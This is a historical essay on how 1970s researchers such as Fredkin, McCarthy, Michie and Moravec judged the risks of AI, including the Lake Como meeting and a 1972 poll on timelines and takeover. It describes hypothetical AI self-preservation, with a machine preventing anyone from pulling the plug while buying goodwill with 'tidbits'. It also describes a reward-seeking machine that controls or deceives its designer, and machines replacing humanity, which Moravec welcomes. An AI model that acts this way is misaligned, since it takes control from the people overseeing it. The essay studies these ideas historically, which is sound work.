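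Fredkin told her in the 1970s that AIs with "independent goals" would eventually exist whatever people did. He allowed that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but thought it would be very hard to keep a machine "a million times smarter than you" as a slave. Pulling the plug would not help, because such a machine could make sure that nobody did, whatever its real motives. It might protect itself by being useful, tossing people "a few tidbits" such as a cure for some disease, whereas Good's machine does so by picking its operators.

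Fredkin said that the Russians were working on AI "like crazy". He did not think this made them evil, because they too could see that a lone scientist might develop it first. He listed thermonuclear war and new biological hazards among the ways the world could destroy itself, and thought that humanity would probably not survive unless many people consciously tried to avoid disaster. But he worried more about small groups than about the American or Soviet government. He could buy a better machine for five dollars than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, and he expected that a paper boy would one day be able to afford the hardware for AI. If the breakthrough came at Stanford, he said, the danger was that the Stanford AI laboratory, rather than the United States, would take over the world.

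Fredkin thought that responsible people should develop AI in the way that promised to be best for society. He said that stopping research, as Weizenbaum wanted, was impossible because somebody somewhere would carry on, and that AI would also be needed to detect anyone building it in secret. The weakness of this argument is that it gives every group that considers itself responsible a reason to hurry. He also told McCorduck that licensing computers had never been practical. Yet the MIT acquaintance remembers him saying, around 1980, that "Computers and AI research should be licensed", because a child in Brazil might build an AI, predict the stock market and become the most powerful person on the planet. Fredkin may have changed his mind, or the acquaintance may have misremembered after four decades, but in both accounts Fredkin feared that someone might build AI without oversight.

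Fredkin complained to McCorduck, "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way." Colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some told him that he was right but that it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it, and others told him to wait until the arrival of AI was more obvious. He thought that would be too late, since machines might do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. Fredkin was describing people who disagreed with him, so he may have been unfair to them. But if some of them did reply this way, AI researchers' public silence does not show that they all thought the danger was imaginary.

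### McCarthy on science fiction

McCarthy disagreed with this way of thinking about AI and explained why in a September 1976 draft commentary on a paper by Minsky. The paper surveyed the field and discussed how science-fiction writers had imagined its future. In a covering letter, McCarthy told Minsky that the paper had promised to discuss the problems and promises of AI, and that recounting novelists' opinions was "inadequate". He said Minsky should either discuss the subject properly or change the introduction.

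The commentary argues that writers have distorted their ideas about robots because a story requires a conflict between roughly equal opponents over important issues, in which one person's effort makes the difference. The author must also hide some idea from the characters until the climax, although in real life it would often occur to most people years before the situation arose. This is a fair criticism of novels and films, and of anyone who imagines a war between people and robots. It applies less well to Good and Fredkin, whose machines far outmatch people and win without a fight.

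McCarthy then considered HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He distinguished programs that only give advice from programs with "operational powers", which can act on their own decisions. He thought nobody should give such powers to a poorly understood program where its actions could be disastrous. He also distinguished using a program's advice as a source of ideas from following it trustingly. This second distinction partly answers Good, whose machine gains control through people who accept its recommendations. But McCarthy was saying what people should do, while the warnings in *Life* were about what competition and convenience would lead them to do.

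McCarthy also thought it a mistake to give machines human motives. A human goal often begins as a means to something else, such as food or approval, then becomes independent, and a person may pursue it even when it defeats its original purpose. Tiredness changes what people want to do over the next five years. Human motives evolved in conditions quite unlike civilisation, and he thought copying them would be "both difficult and inappropriate". He preferred an obedient machine that had to inform its user fully of the consequences of every course of action it was considering, and he thought this was attainable.

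Another part of the same commentary suggests that the difficulty is speed. McCarthy wrote that, apart from a few special kinds of arithmetic, a program can do nothing in a second that its designer could not do in a year. He meant this as a limit on machines, but it also means that a person might need a year to check a second's work. The user would have to rely on the machine's own summary of the consequences, which requires already trusting it. McCarthy claimed only that the dangers would differ from those in fiction, not that there would be none.

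He was also unwilling to name a date. According to Muehlhauser, he said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take "five to 500 years".

### Moravec and Jastrow on humanity's successors

Hans Moravec, who was McCarthy's student at Stanford, thought that the field needed faster computers more than it needed Einsteins. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay that he revised in 1978, describes his attempts to steer a vehicle by television camera with a program that took several minutes to process each picture. He estimated that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and reached this figure in two ways:

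- Human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations a second to a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times slower.
- The brain has about 40 billion neurons, and each can change state about a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, a few million times the PDP-10's rate.

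Moravec estimated that a million small computers at $1,000 each would close the gap, for a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, reducing the total to a million dollars. Machines that think as well as people could therefore appear in the late 1980s, and 15 years later they might cost no more than a pocket calculator. His forecast assumed that software would keep pace, and he thought writing it should become easier because big computers help programmers. But nobody can work out what program to run from an estimate of the brain's speed, and no machine that thought as well as people had appeared by the end of the 1980s.

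Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy and most of the field believed existing computers were fast enough for AI. Fredkin agreed, and around 1980 he told his MIT acquaintance that a VAX, a half-million-dollar computer, might be able to run a full AI if someone discovered the secret. Whether computers were fast enough affects how much warning people could expect. If only an idea was missing, one person could produce AI suddenly, as Fredkin feared, whereas anyone could follow a shortage of computing power as it shrank year by year. Moravec added that researchers avoided saying their computers were too weak, partly because AI might then seem impractical and lose funding. That is a reason to discount some of the field's optimism, although Moravec had his own interest in getting bigger computers.

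Moravec predicted that however benevolent the machines were, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed". Machines would be cheaper to produce and maintain than people, could live in space, and could redesign themselves. Communities with more machines would expand faster, and their human members would become "a parasitic drag". In the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and a descendant of human culture, "but not our genes", would inherit the universe. None of this requires people to hand over power or machines to seize it. Moravec evidently expected people to disappear, not just to be outnumbered, because he suggested that the machines could keep enough information to reconstitute human beings if the occasion arose.

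He presented all this as good news. He argued that everyone dies anyway and can hope to live on only through children and culture, so people should want their culture to become as capable as possible. He called holding it back "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because it would leave the culture exposed to the next asteroid or deadly virus. For anyone who wanted to survive in person, he suggested that a robot surgeon might replace the brain with a computer simulation, about a hundred neurons at a time, while the patient stayed awake.

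Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, used computers in his work but was not an AI researcher. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for *Time* magazine in the late 1970s, he wrote "We are still in control", but said that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946 while the brain had hardly changed. He expected people to see the computer as "an emergent form of life" in about 15 years, and its reasoning power to begin to match the brain's in the 1990s. He answered the objection that computers have no drives by saying that programmers can supply them. He said Samuel's checkers program had acquired a "will to win" when Samuel made it search further ahead whenever it was losing, although Samuel himself had told Wiener that machines have no will.

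In the second half of the *Time* essay, Jastrow described a prediction by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, that people and computers would form a partnership in which people supplied electricity and spare parts and computers looked after people's social and economic needs. "The partnership will not last very long," Jastrow added, because a new and more intelligent species would arise, probably made of silicon. But he also thought this species would take about a million years to evolve. He based the short timescale on computers and the million years on fossils, and did not reconcile the two. A critic in *The New York Review of Books* objected to his use of fossils, arguing that even if life had progressed towards greater intelligence, that would not guarantee a further advance from people to machines.

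None of these five men gave much support to *Life*'s most political forecast, that planners and generals would hand the economy and defence to computers. They said more about machines surpassing people, and disagreed about whether to welcome the consequences.

| Speaker | Outclassing | Delegation | Takeover | Hope or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | Between 1984 and 2004 | People accept the machine's advice, even on who operates it | Possible, so people must watch its motivation | Mainly a warning |
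| Fredkin, 1977–79 | Expected, no date | Not a main theme | A serious danger once machines have their own goals | A warning, with a case for continuing research |
| McCarthy, 1976–77 | AI in 5 to 500 years | Unwise if people do not understand the program | Real dangers will differ from those in fiction | Practical caution |
| Moravec, 1976–78 | From the late 1980s | Not needed for his argument | Machines outgrow and replace people | A hope |
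| Jastrow, late 1970s | Computers begin to match the brain in the 1990s | Computers look after social and economic needs | A silicon species succeeds humanity | Calm acceptance |

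## John McCarthy's 1972 letter and the closed meeting at Lake Como

McCarthy had held most of the views he expressed in 1976 and 1977 for several years. On 21 April 1972 he wrote to Donald Michie about a small closed meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence, which Michie was organising for that June at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. McCarthy listed eleven points to show the position he would take there. The letter is good evidence of what he believed, because he was writing privately to a colleague who knew the field and no journalist could embellish his words.

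### McCarthy's eleven points

McCarthy started by agreeing with the boldest claim in *Life*, writing that it was "probably possible" to make programs "more intelligent than humans in every way". The wait "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years", he wrote, because it depended on fundamental discoveries. He thought researchers had probably not even identified the fundamental problems, and that the field might need another Newton or Einstein.

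Such a wide range is of little use for planning, but it follows from McCarthy's reasoning, since nobody can predict when a stroke of genius will come. He gave no probabilities, so he may have thought five years was a real prospect or merely something he couldn't rule out. Minsky's later claim that he had held a similarly wide estimate is somewhat easier to believe because at least one colleague was using nearly the same formula in 1972.

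McCarthy then dismissed the idea of robots and people as equal partners. He argued that equality would be brief, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". In Good's argument the machine has to design its successor, and in Minsky's it has to educate itself, but McCarthy's argument requires only better hardware. He assumed that a faster computer makes the same program more intelligent. That is roughly true of chess programs, which can search further ahead in the time available, but a program with a poor understanding of the world might only make the same mistakes faster.

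McCarthy thought robots were unlikely to want freedom or power, because someone would have to make a deliberate effort to give a program motives as complicated as a human being's. He considered it easier and better to program computers "to tell us how to achieve goals subject to constraints". He believed that, with adequate safeguards, people would understand the consequences of acting on a computer's advice, and that AI would help them understand the effects of different policies much better than they did in 1972. He therefore thought it unlikely both that people would give computers control of decisions and that startling consequences would follow.

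This contradicts *Life*'s forecast of delegation but does not fully answer it. A general might understand what an automatic system could do and still install it because the other side had one.

McCarthy considered AI's effect on human motivation the largest unknown. He thought AI might help people move towards full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover, and whether humanity would be motivated to occupy the whole galaxy.

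All these reassurances depend on the assumption that people will build AI by working out what intelligence is and programming computers accordingly. McCarthy advocated this approach and thought it the most likely to succeed. He warned that the alternative, building a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements, "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". He wrote that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button "may find it easier to do this by controlling him" than by "catering to his whims".

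The designer in this example presses the button when he gets useful work, but the machine aims only to have the button pressed. While it is weak, it can earn its reward only by pleasing him. A more capable machine might deceive or threaten him instead if that were easier. The example undermines McCarthy's own argument that robots would seek power only if someone deliberately gave them human-like goals, because this machine needs no human motive to seek control over a person, only the aim of getting its reward. Wiener's bottle factory also served the wrong purpose, but it did not try to manage its owner. McCarthy added that existing efforts of this kind were "too primitive to be dangerous".

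McCarthy concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait. He argued that once people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies and could also ask the machine. Asking the machine has the same weakness as Good's 1965 proviso, since people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice.

McCarthy also considered whether people should keep AI out of scientific discovery, just as mountaineers don't consider landing on the summit by helicopter. He replied that if science had to become a game, "better later than sooner", because humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help. He expected the modest AI that existing knowledge allowed to have less social effect than the home computer console and the information systems that would come with it. He was therefore "somewhat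 doubtful" that the meeting would be useful and wrote that "we may just waste each other's time."

### How Michie arranged the meeting

McCarthy attended the meeting anyway. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs it from Michie's papers and the files of the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that hosted it. Michie discussed the idea with the Foundation by telephone in August 1970, three months before the *Life* article appeared, so the article cannot have prompted him. The arrangements took almost two years. The Foundation had funded the Dartmouth meeting and had owned the villa since 1959, according to its timeline.

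Michie had not yet written anything substantial on the subject, so he sent the Foundation a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, *Social implications of intelligent machines*. Gregory, an experimental psychologist, had helped found Michie's department at Edinburgh before moving to Bristol. In Powell's account, Gregory argued that psychologists had no agreed definition of intelligence, and that the social consequences of an intelligent machine would vary greatly with the kind of intelligence it had. He wanted machine intelligence to differ substantially from the human kind, to avoid the worst effects.

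He also concluded from the history of engineering that "important effects arise from completely unnoticed origins". Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people became ill. If he was right, even a careful list of the risks of AI would probably leave out some of the important ones.

Gregory, who had studied moral sciences at Cambridge, thought that the most important questions might concern "the ethics of responsibility". His detailed example was a machine that acts as a judge. Gregory held that no measurement of outcomes, such as a comparison of its error rate with that of human judges, could settle whether to use it, because the question is a moral one. This objection to delegation does not depend on the machine being stupid or hostile, since a defendant might reasonably want somebody to be accountable for the sentence even if the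 machine gave better verdicts than any person.

The Foundation asked several outside scientists for advice. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer then at the Salk Institute in California, replied that a conference "on the same theme and standard" as Gregory's paper certainly deserved support. So at least some people outside AI thought its social effects worth a serious meeting. Fear of technology was also respectable at the Foundation. In *The President's Review and Annual Report 1972* (1972), the Rockefeller Foundation's new president, John Knowles, traced the public's fear and despair to "a massive scientific and technological machine run wild". But he was thinking of nuclear weapons and population growth, and he took office only after the meeting.

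In April 1971 Michie still intended to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". He promised "some very startling social repercussions" and listed only threats, including unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers. The final title was *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Powell considers the change significant because it moved attention from researchers' duties to the possible effects of their work, including its benefits.

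The new wording made that easier, but Michie may simply have followed the title of Gregory's paper, which he had been using to win support. The British Library catalogue lists a letter about the conference under the new title in a file dated 26 to 31 March 1972, so he had probably settled on it by then.

### Who came

Nine of the ten men who took part worked in or near computer research. Besides Michie and McCarthy, they were Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM, and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. (McCarthy wrote his letter from Stanford, though Powell places him at MIT.) The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in machine intelligence, whom Michie invited as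 a "lay assessor".

Seymour Papert, Nils Nilsson and Bernard Meltzer of Edinburgh could not attend, and Gregory did not travel to Italy. Minsky, Good, Fredkin and Simon were also absent, so apart from McCarthy the meeting lacked the people whose predictions had attracted most attention. Michie circulated Good's 1965 paper and a new article in which Weizenbaum criticised reliance on computer scientists to protect the public. He also circulated two technical papers, one by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and one by Green, neither of which discusses social effects. Powell points out that Michie omitted Wiener's 1960 article and a large literature by other scholars on technology and scientific responsibility.

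William Olson, who directed the villa, wrote at the time that besides "computerologists" the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". It did have a psychologist at hand, Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University. Michie insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference, and Olson gave way but still classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". Green's outline of the discussion contains no identifiable contribution from her.

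The participants nevertheless had some practical experience of government. Taylor had spent five years at ARPA, and Green had also worked for the Defense Department. Both men were well placed to judge Darrach's suggestion in *Life* that officers would let a computer plan a war.

### Risks, remedies and benefits

Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. He asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence and when the research would yield significant industrial products, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Powell does not report the answers, but Michie gave the same survey to 67 computer scientists in 1972.

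Green wrote an outline of the discussion. As Powell quotes it, the group identified these risks:

- people lose freedom as they transfer decisions to machines;
- people lose control because they cannot understand complex systems;
- autonomous networks that run cities disregard human values;
- machine intelligence provides "aids for political megalomaniacs";
- better techniques of social detection, persuasion and coercion make possible a "democratic tyranny";
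- countries enter into "cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence.

The list supports one part of the *Life* article better than anything the researchers published in the 1970s. A group of specialists, with no reporter present, thought that people could lose their freedom through delegation and lose control through complexity. They worried at least as much about people who would use machines to dominate others. But none of these risks requires a machine that schemes against its owner, as McCarthy's reward-seeking machine might. The risks that Powell quotes also omit the "military dangers" in Michie's 1971 plan, although two men who knew the Pentagon were present.

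Michie described one of these dangers more fully the following year in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). Engineers would first computerise a city's separate services, such as telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking and hospitals, and then join these networks into larger systems. All this would happen "anyway", through ordinary computing. Later the systems would probably become able to plan and make decisions, using techniques from robots built for space or the oceans. City dwellers might then depend on systems that "could no longer be fully understood or controlled".

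The argument is better than Minsky's in *Life* because it is more cautious. It doesn't depend on a date for human-level AI, an intelligence explosion or a Soviet rival. An engineer might recommend each step for good reasons, and the danger appears only at the end, when nobody can do without the result. It works only if people allow the networks to make decisions as well as carry messages between offices, and Michie said only that this seemed likely.

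He suggested auditing computer programs, developing "program-understanding programs", and writing programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Using one program to check another is less circular than it may sound, because the checker can be much simpler than the system it examines, and people can test it separately. But an audit only reveals a problem, and doesn't provide a replacement for a faulty system that a city can't run without.

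Green's outline proposed guarding against political megalomaniacs through "state monitoring and control of access to large database systems" and monitoring at "critical links in society". These measures might stop a private group from seizing the databases, but they would hardly restrain a megalomaniac who had won an election, since he would be in charge of the state that ran them. They would also give officials more of the power of detection that the group feared under "democratic tyranny". Powell reports no remedy for cut-throat competition between countries. A remedy would presumably have required governments to agree, and the participants had no diplomat or political scientist to consult.

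Green also listed benefits, about as many as the risks. They included a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, "computer-based education", help for artists, composers and writers, and a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to scientific understanding. Michie added that intelligent machines in factories could restore the variety of goods that craftsmen once made, and that hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writing. The outline listed the merging of people and intelligent computers into "mixed societies" separately, as "controversial as to whether good or bad". At least some of the group evidently did not regard the end of a purely human society as a disaster, and neither did Quillian or Moravec.

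The participants signed a joint conclusion and sent it to the Foundation. They agreed that increasingly important social consequences "can now be seen to be following" from computer science and automation. But they proposed no action, saying the technology had yet to be "developed to any significant degree".

### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie did not want to wait, and in August 1972, two months after the meeting, he published an article in *New Scientist* that ACM SIGART summarised in its October newsletter. He reported Good's opinion that once a chess program could defeat the world champion, an ultraintelligent machine would be no more than five years away. A computer beat the champion in 1997, but no ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2002. Michie also wrote in *Nature* that the group's outline was an early stage of "a study expected to occupy a number of years".

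Michie's colleagues had made no such commitment. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others for more work. Michie nevertheless asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same working party. He admitted that the meeting had dealt only "superficially" with educational and political questions, and proposed calling expert witnesses on them.

He then tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He had first planned to attach the meeting to one of the regular Machine Intelligence workshops, but he separated the two to invite what he called "broadening influences". One was Michael Hurst, a fellow in history and politics at St John's College, Oxford, whom he wanted to write a book on the subject. Another was Shirley Williams, a minister in Britain's Labour government.

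The Spetsai guest list was a considerable change from 1972. Michie's letters to Balfour show that he had turned to a historian and a politician partly because researchers were not interested. By then Balfour, the banker, was his main correspondent on the social effects of AI. If Michie had persuaded Williams to come, a government minister would have discussed the risks of AI with researchers, a step towards official attention. Years later he appointed her to the board of the Turing Institute, an AI laboratory he set up in Glasgow in 1983.

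Michie raised the subject again at a Machine Intelligence workshop in Leningrad in 1977, where he argued for collaboration between East and West. In *Life*, Minsky had spoken of the Russians as rivals, but Michie, a former communist and lifelong socialist, saw Soviet researchers as people he could work with. He wrote to Balfour that it was important to collaborate on "neutral soil".

Sometime before 1984 he also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh, which the British Library lists among his papers as "Machine Intelligence: Philosophy, Social Implications and Practice". The only preliminary reading he set was Firschein and colleagues (1973), a systematic study of products that AI research might lead to and their effects on society. L. Stephen Coles, who had set Shakey its platform task, co-wrote it. As editor of the ACM SIGART newsletter, Coles had announced in October 1972 that three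 Californian societies would prepare a Delphi-type questionnaire on AI's future achievements and their social consequences. Some American researchers therefore cared enough about the effects of their work to help forecast them, though few would travel to Greece to discuss what to do about them.

### Was 1972 too early?

Powell argues that the participants were "disingenuous" when they said 1972 was too early to speculate about the social effects of their research. She thinks they said this because their funding was under threat and because of their own politically informed speculation about the future. They clearly did speculate, since they filled in a forecasting questionnaire and listed specific risks, some of which Powell thinks later came true with remarkable accuracy.

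But they probably did not contradict themselves. Powell attributes the words "too early to speculate" to McCarthy, citing a much later book by Margaret Boden. The words are not in his letter, where he speculated about machines, motives and the galaxy. Powell also quotes a speech she says he planned for the meeting, but it is almost certainly the same text as the letter, since it has the same date and a nearly identical sentence. McCarthy wanted to postpone policy, and someone can think it worth guessing what a technology will do while still thinking it too early to make rules for it. The signed conclusion can be read the same way, since the participants acknowledged consequences but declined to recommend anything.

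The charge about money rests mainly on Michie. The mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the Science Research Council, and Michie had reason to fear for his grants. In February 1972 Michie wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell connects the threat to Michie's funding with the meeting's change of subject from dangers alone to dangers and benefits. This is plausible, since a researcher whose funding is at risk has good reason to advertise what his work can do.

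It does not explain why the group called for delay. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill, and he pressed hardest for further discussion. Balfour had no research grant to protect, yet he too was unsure "the time is yet right to embark on any such exercise". McCarthy worked in California, beyond Lighthill's reach, and told the organiser that the meeting might be a waste of time. If the group had wanted more of the Foundation's money, an urgent conclusion would have helped more than a cautious one. The participants may still have feared that an alarming statement would upset their main funders, but Powell does not quote anyone saying so. She says that further research is needed on how financial and intellectual motives combined in each person.

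She attributes McCarthy's caution to his optimism about AI, and there is good evidence that he was optimistic. In January 1973 he drafted an introduction to *Technology and the Enhancement of Man* (1973), in which he said that humanity would survive even if it paid little attention to his advice. He confined the book to technologies that seemed feasible with existing scientific knowledge, and he did not count human-level AI among them. He therefore had a consistent reason to plan for other inventions and leave AI until later. His optimism may have suited him, but it could still have been sincere.

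McCarthy's argument for waiting is also the best reply to Powell. Rules drafted in 1972 would have been for machines nobody knew how to build. The people who eventually built them would know which dangers were real and which safeguards worked. Powell unintentionally supports him when she notes that researchers later largely replaced the symbolic methods of the 1970s, in which programmers write out knowledge and rules of reasoning, with neural networks, which learn from examples. Detailed safeguards for the programs of 1972 might have been useless for neural networks.

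This reply assumes there will be enough time between understanding AI and having to deal with it, and McCarthy's own letter gives reason to doubt that. He thought that a single discovery might bring human-level AI within five years, and that the next computer would take it well beyond human level. Anyone who waited for the discovery might then have only a few years to agree on a policy, including with rival countries.

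The builders must also understand what they have built. McCarthy expected this because he thought people would succeed by understanding intelligence, but he recognised that they might not understand a self-improving system. Choosing between these approaches was a policy question that researchers had to face before human-level AI arrived, and he had already recommended the approach based on understanding. Neural networks have more in common with the self-improving system, because their designers often cannot explain how a trained network reaches its answers. A field that built AI this way could not count on knowing the consequences by the time it had the machine.

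McCarthy's argument also does not cover the risks that did not depend on human-level AI. The group expected ordinary computing to produce connected city networks, and it feared databases in the hands of tyrants. Governments could have started auditing programs or restricting access to databases without waiting for another Einstein. Other writers in the 1970s saw no need to wait. Firschein and colleagues called machines of human complexity "still remote" but thought it "increasingly important" to understand AI's potential impact, because computer applications were already gaining influence over human affairs. Boden (1977), in *Social implications of intelligent machines*, discussed precautions that programmers could take when writing and presenting their programs. Powell's criticism of the delay is justified for these nearer dangers, though she has not shown that the participants were insincere.

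## Polls of researchers in 1972 and 1973

Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists also filled in Michie's questionnaire in the same year as the men at Lake Como. Michie reported some of the results in *Nature* in February 1973. He admitted that nobody had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop or how it would affect society, so one could only collect opinions. The poll is still the best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected, because it reached far more people than journalists and historians have quoted.

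### When human-level AI would come

Michie described the respondents as working "in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". They gave dates for adult human intelligence and for industrial products. They also estimated when machine intelligence research would contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain research would contribute to machine intelligence. Michie published the answers as a graph. Muehlhauser's percentages for the first question come from a clearer table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973).

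| Wait for human-level AI, from 1972 | Calendar date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| More than 20 and up to 50 years | 1993 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents instead of 67, perhaps because a few people skipped this question. On her count, the three groups contained roughly 17, 20 and 26 people.

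*Michie Survey*, a summary of the poll by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, says that almost everyone expected to wait more than twenty years. That cannot be right if 27 per cent chose twenty years or less. The summary also says that the answers fell into three roughly equal groups, at 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Probably most people in the earliest group chose exactly 20 years, and almost nobody chose less.

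The three to eight years that *Life* attributed to Minsky would have ended in 1978 at the latest. If most of the optimists in the poll meant 1992, even their date was at least 14 years later. The unnamed researchers who had told Darrach "give us 15 years", or until 1985, also gave a much earlier date than most of the field, so a reader of *Life* who took either date for the general opinion of computer scientists would have been badly misled.

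Michie's article suggests why people close to the work might have been cautious. He listed seven abilities that a program would need before it could count as a primitive working model of intelligence. For example, it had to form its own picture of its surroundings and recover when a plan failed. The software that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back scored well on only one of the seven, because its programmers could plan for every likely situation in advance. A trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, he wrote, since the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet. By 1973, each ability existed in some experimental program. Researchers understood inductive generalisation the least. This is the ability to draw general lessons from particular cases, and Michie considered it central to intelligence.

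The poll's dates are less precise than they look in the table. The form apparently offered nothing between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who expected a 35-year wait had to choose an answer that was off by 15 years. The longest category may also combine people who expected human-level AI in 2030 with people who thought it would never come. Each respondent gave a single date and did not say how confident they were.

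A single predicted date doesn't show how uncertain the respondent was. In 2014 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. Muehlhauser (2015) reports in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* that it asked for the years by which the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, so a typical respondent saw an even chance within about 36 years but also a one-in-ten chance within about ten. If the respondents of 1972 were similarly unsure, many who chose fifty years might have allowed a small chance of human-level AI by the early 1980s, and so considered Minsky's reported timetable improbable but not absurd.

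Müller and Bostrom defined their machine as one that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 1972 poll's phrase "adult human level" could mean that, or it could mean a program that holds a sensible conversation. Two respondents in 1972 could therefore have agreed completely about the future of computing and still have given dates decades apart.

### The field's reputation for optimism

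Early AI researchers are famous for expecting success within a few years, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in January 2015 that the poll counts against this reputation. The median respondent chose fifty years. In almost all the later surveys she knew of, the median was only thirty to forty years, although the people who answered those had seen several more decades go by without human-level AI. Nearly three quarters of the 1972 respondents had not yet been proved wrong when she wrote. (That is no longer true. No machine had an adult's general intelligence in 2022, so only the 42 per cent who chose the longest wait escaped being too early.)

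Grace considered whether Michie's respondents might have been unusual. She noted that a collection of forecasts compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. She argued that if the 63 people in the poll disagreed with those eleven, the eleven were the outliers.

The two groups do seem to have disagreed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examines six public statements from before 1980 and finds that all six predicted a wait shorter than the whole collection's median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each statement would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64. So the researchers who made public predictions in those years really were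 more optimistic than later forecasters, and the people in the poll were not. Grace suggested that this is because public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers anyway. Neither researchers nor reporters have much reason to publicize a prediction that human-level AI will arrive in 2022.

She acknowledged that the coarse scale weakens her comparison with later surveys, because some respondents who chose fifty years may have meant thirty-five. But it does not remove the difference entirely. When respondents are ordered by the date they expected, the median falls about seven tenths of the way through the group that chose fifty years, after most of those who might have rounded up from thirty-five.

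The poll's date is a more serious limit. By 1972 Simon's ten-year forecasts had failed, and researchers had had time to learn from that, so the poll is not evidence of what most of them believed in 1957 or 1965. Grace acknowledged that they may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days. The poll also does not show that the field's leaders avoided such optimism. Simon made his predictions in his own name, and a government deciding whether to fund a laboratory was more likely to hear from its director than from the 26 or so people who expected to wait beyond 2022 for human-level machines. The poll does refute the idea that AI researchers as a group were still promising such machines within a few years when *Life* visited them.

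### The risk of takeover

Michie also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". He reported the result in one sentence and then immediately discussed the dangers of computer networks that run cities.

Nearly half of the specialists who answered saw a serious risk that machines would end up in charge, but Michie did not say how many had answered. His phrase "of those replying" implies that some had not, and people who found the question silly were probably the most likely to leave it blank. If all 67 answered, more than thirty thought the risk substantial or worse, but if only thirty answered, about fifteen did, which is less than a quarter of the whole sample.

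"Substantial" was also open to interpretation. One respondent might have used it for a one-in-twenty chance, because that is a lot when the stakes are so high, while another might have kept it for something close to even odds. Michie reported no answer between "negligible" and "substantial", so someone who thought the risk small but real had to exaggerate or dismiss it. The word "ultimate" removed any time limit, so someone who expected human-level AI in the twenty-second century could call the risk of takeover substantial without thinking that anyone alive in 1972 needed to act. Michie did not publish the answers to the two questions matched by respondent, so readers cannot tell whether the people who feared a takeover also expected intelligent machines soon.

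The question also did not specify how a takeover would happen, so it covered both machines seizing power and people gradually handing them every important decision. It did not specify whether the outcome would be bad, although the word "risk" suggests that it would be. Someone who expected machines to replace people and welcomed it, as Moravec did a few years later, might still have ticked "overwhelming".

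It is also unclear how Michie chose his respondents or how many people ignored the form. If he mainly approached people he knew, as he did for the Lake Como meeting, he may have reached an unusual number who were interested in such questions. AI Impacts could not tell whether he had run the poll himself, but Powell has largely settled that point by finding the questionnaire under Michie's name in the Rockefeller Foundation's archive.

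Even with these doubts, the answers show that concern about machine control extended well beyond the few men who talked about it in public. Fifteen computer scientists would outnumber all the researchers on record as warning of a takeover by then. Fredkin complained that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry, but quite a few of his colleagues would probably have agreed that the risk was real. However, answering a poll takes a few seconds and does not commit anyone to changing their research.

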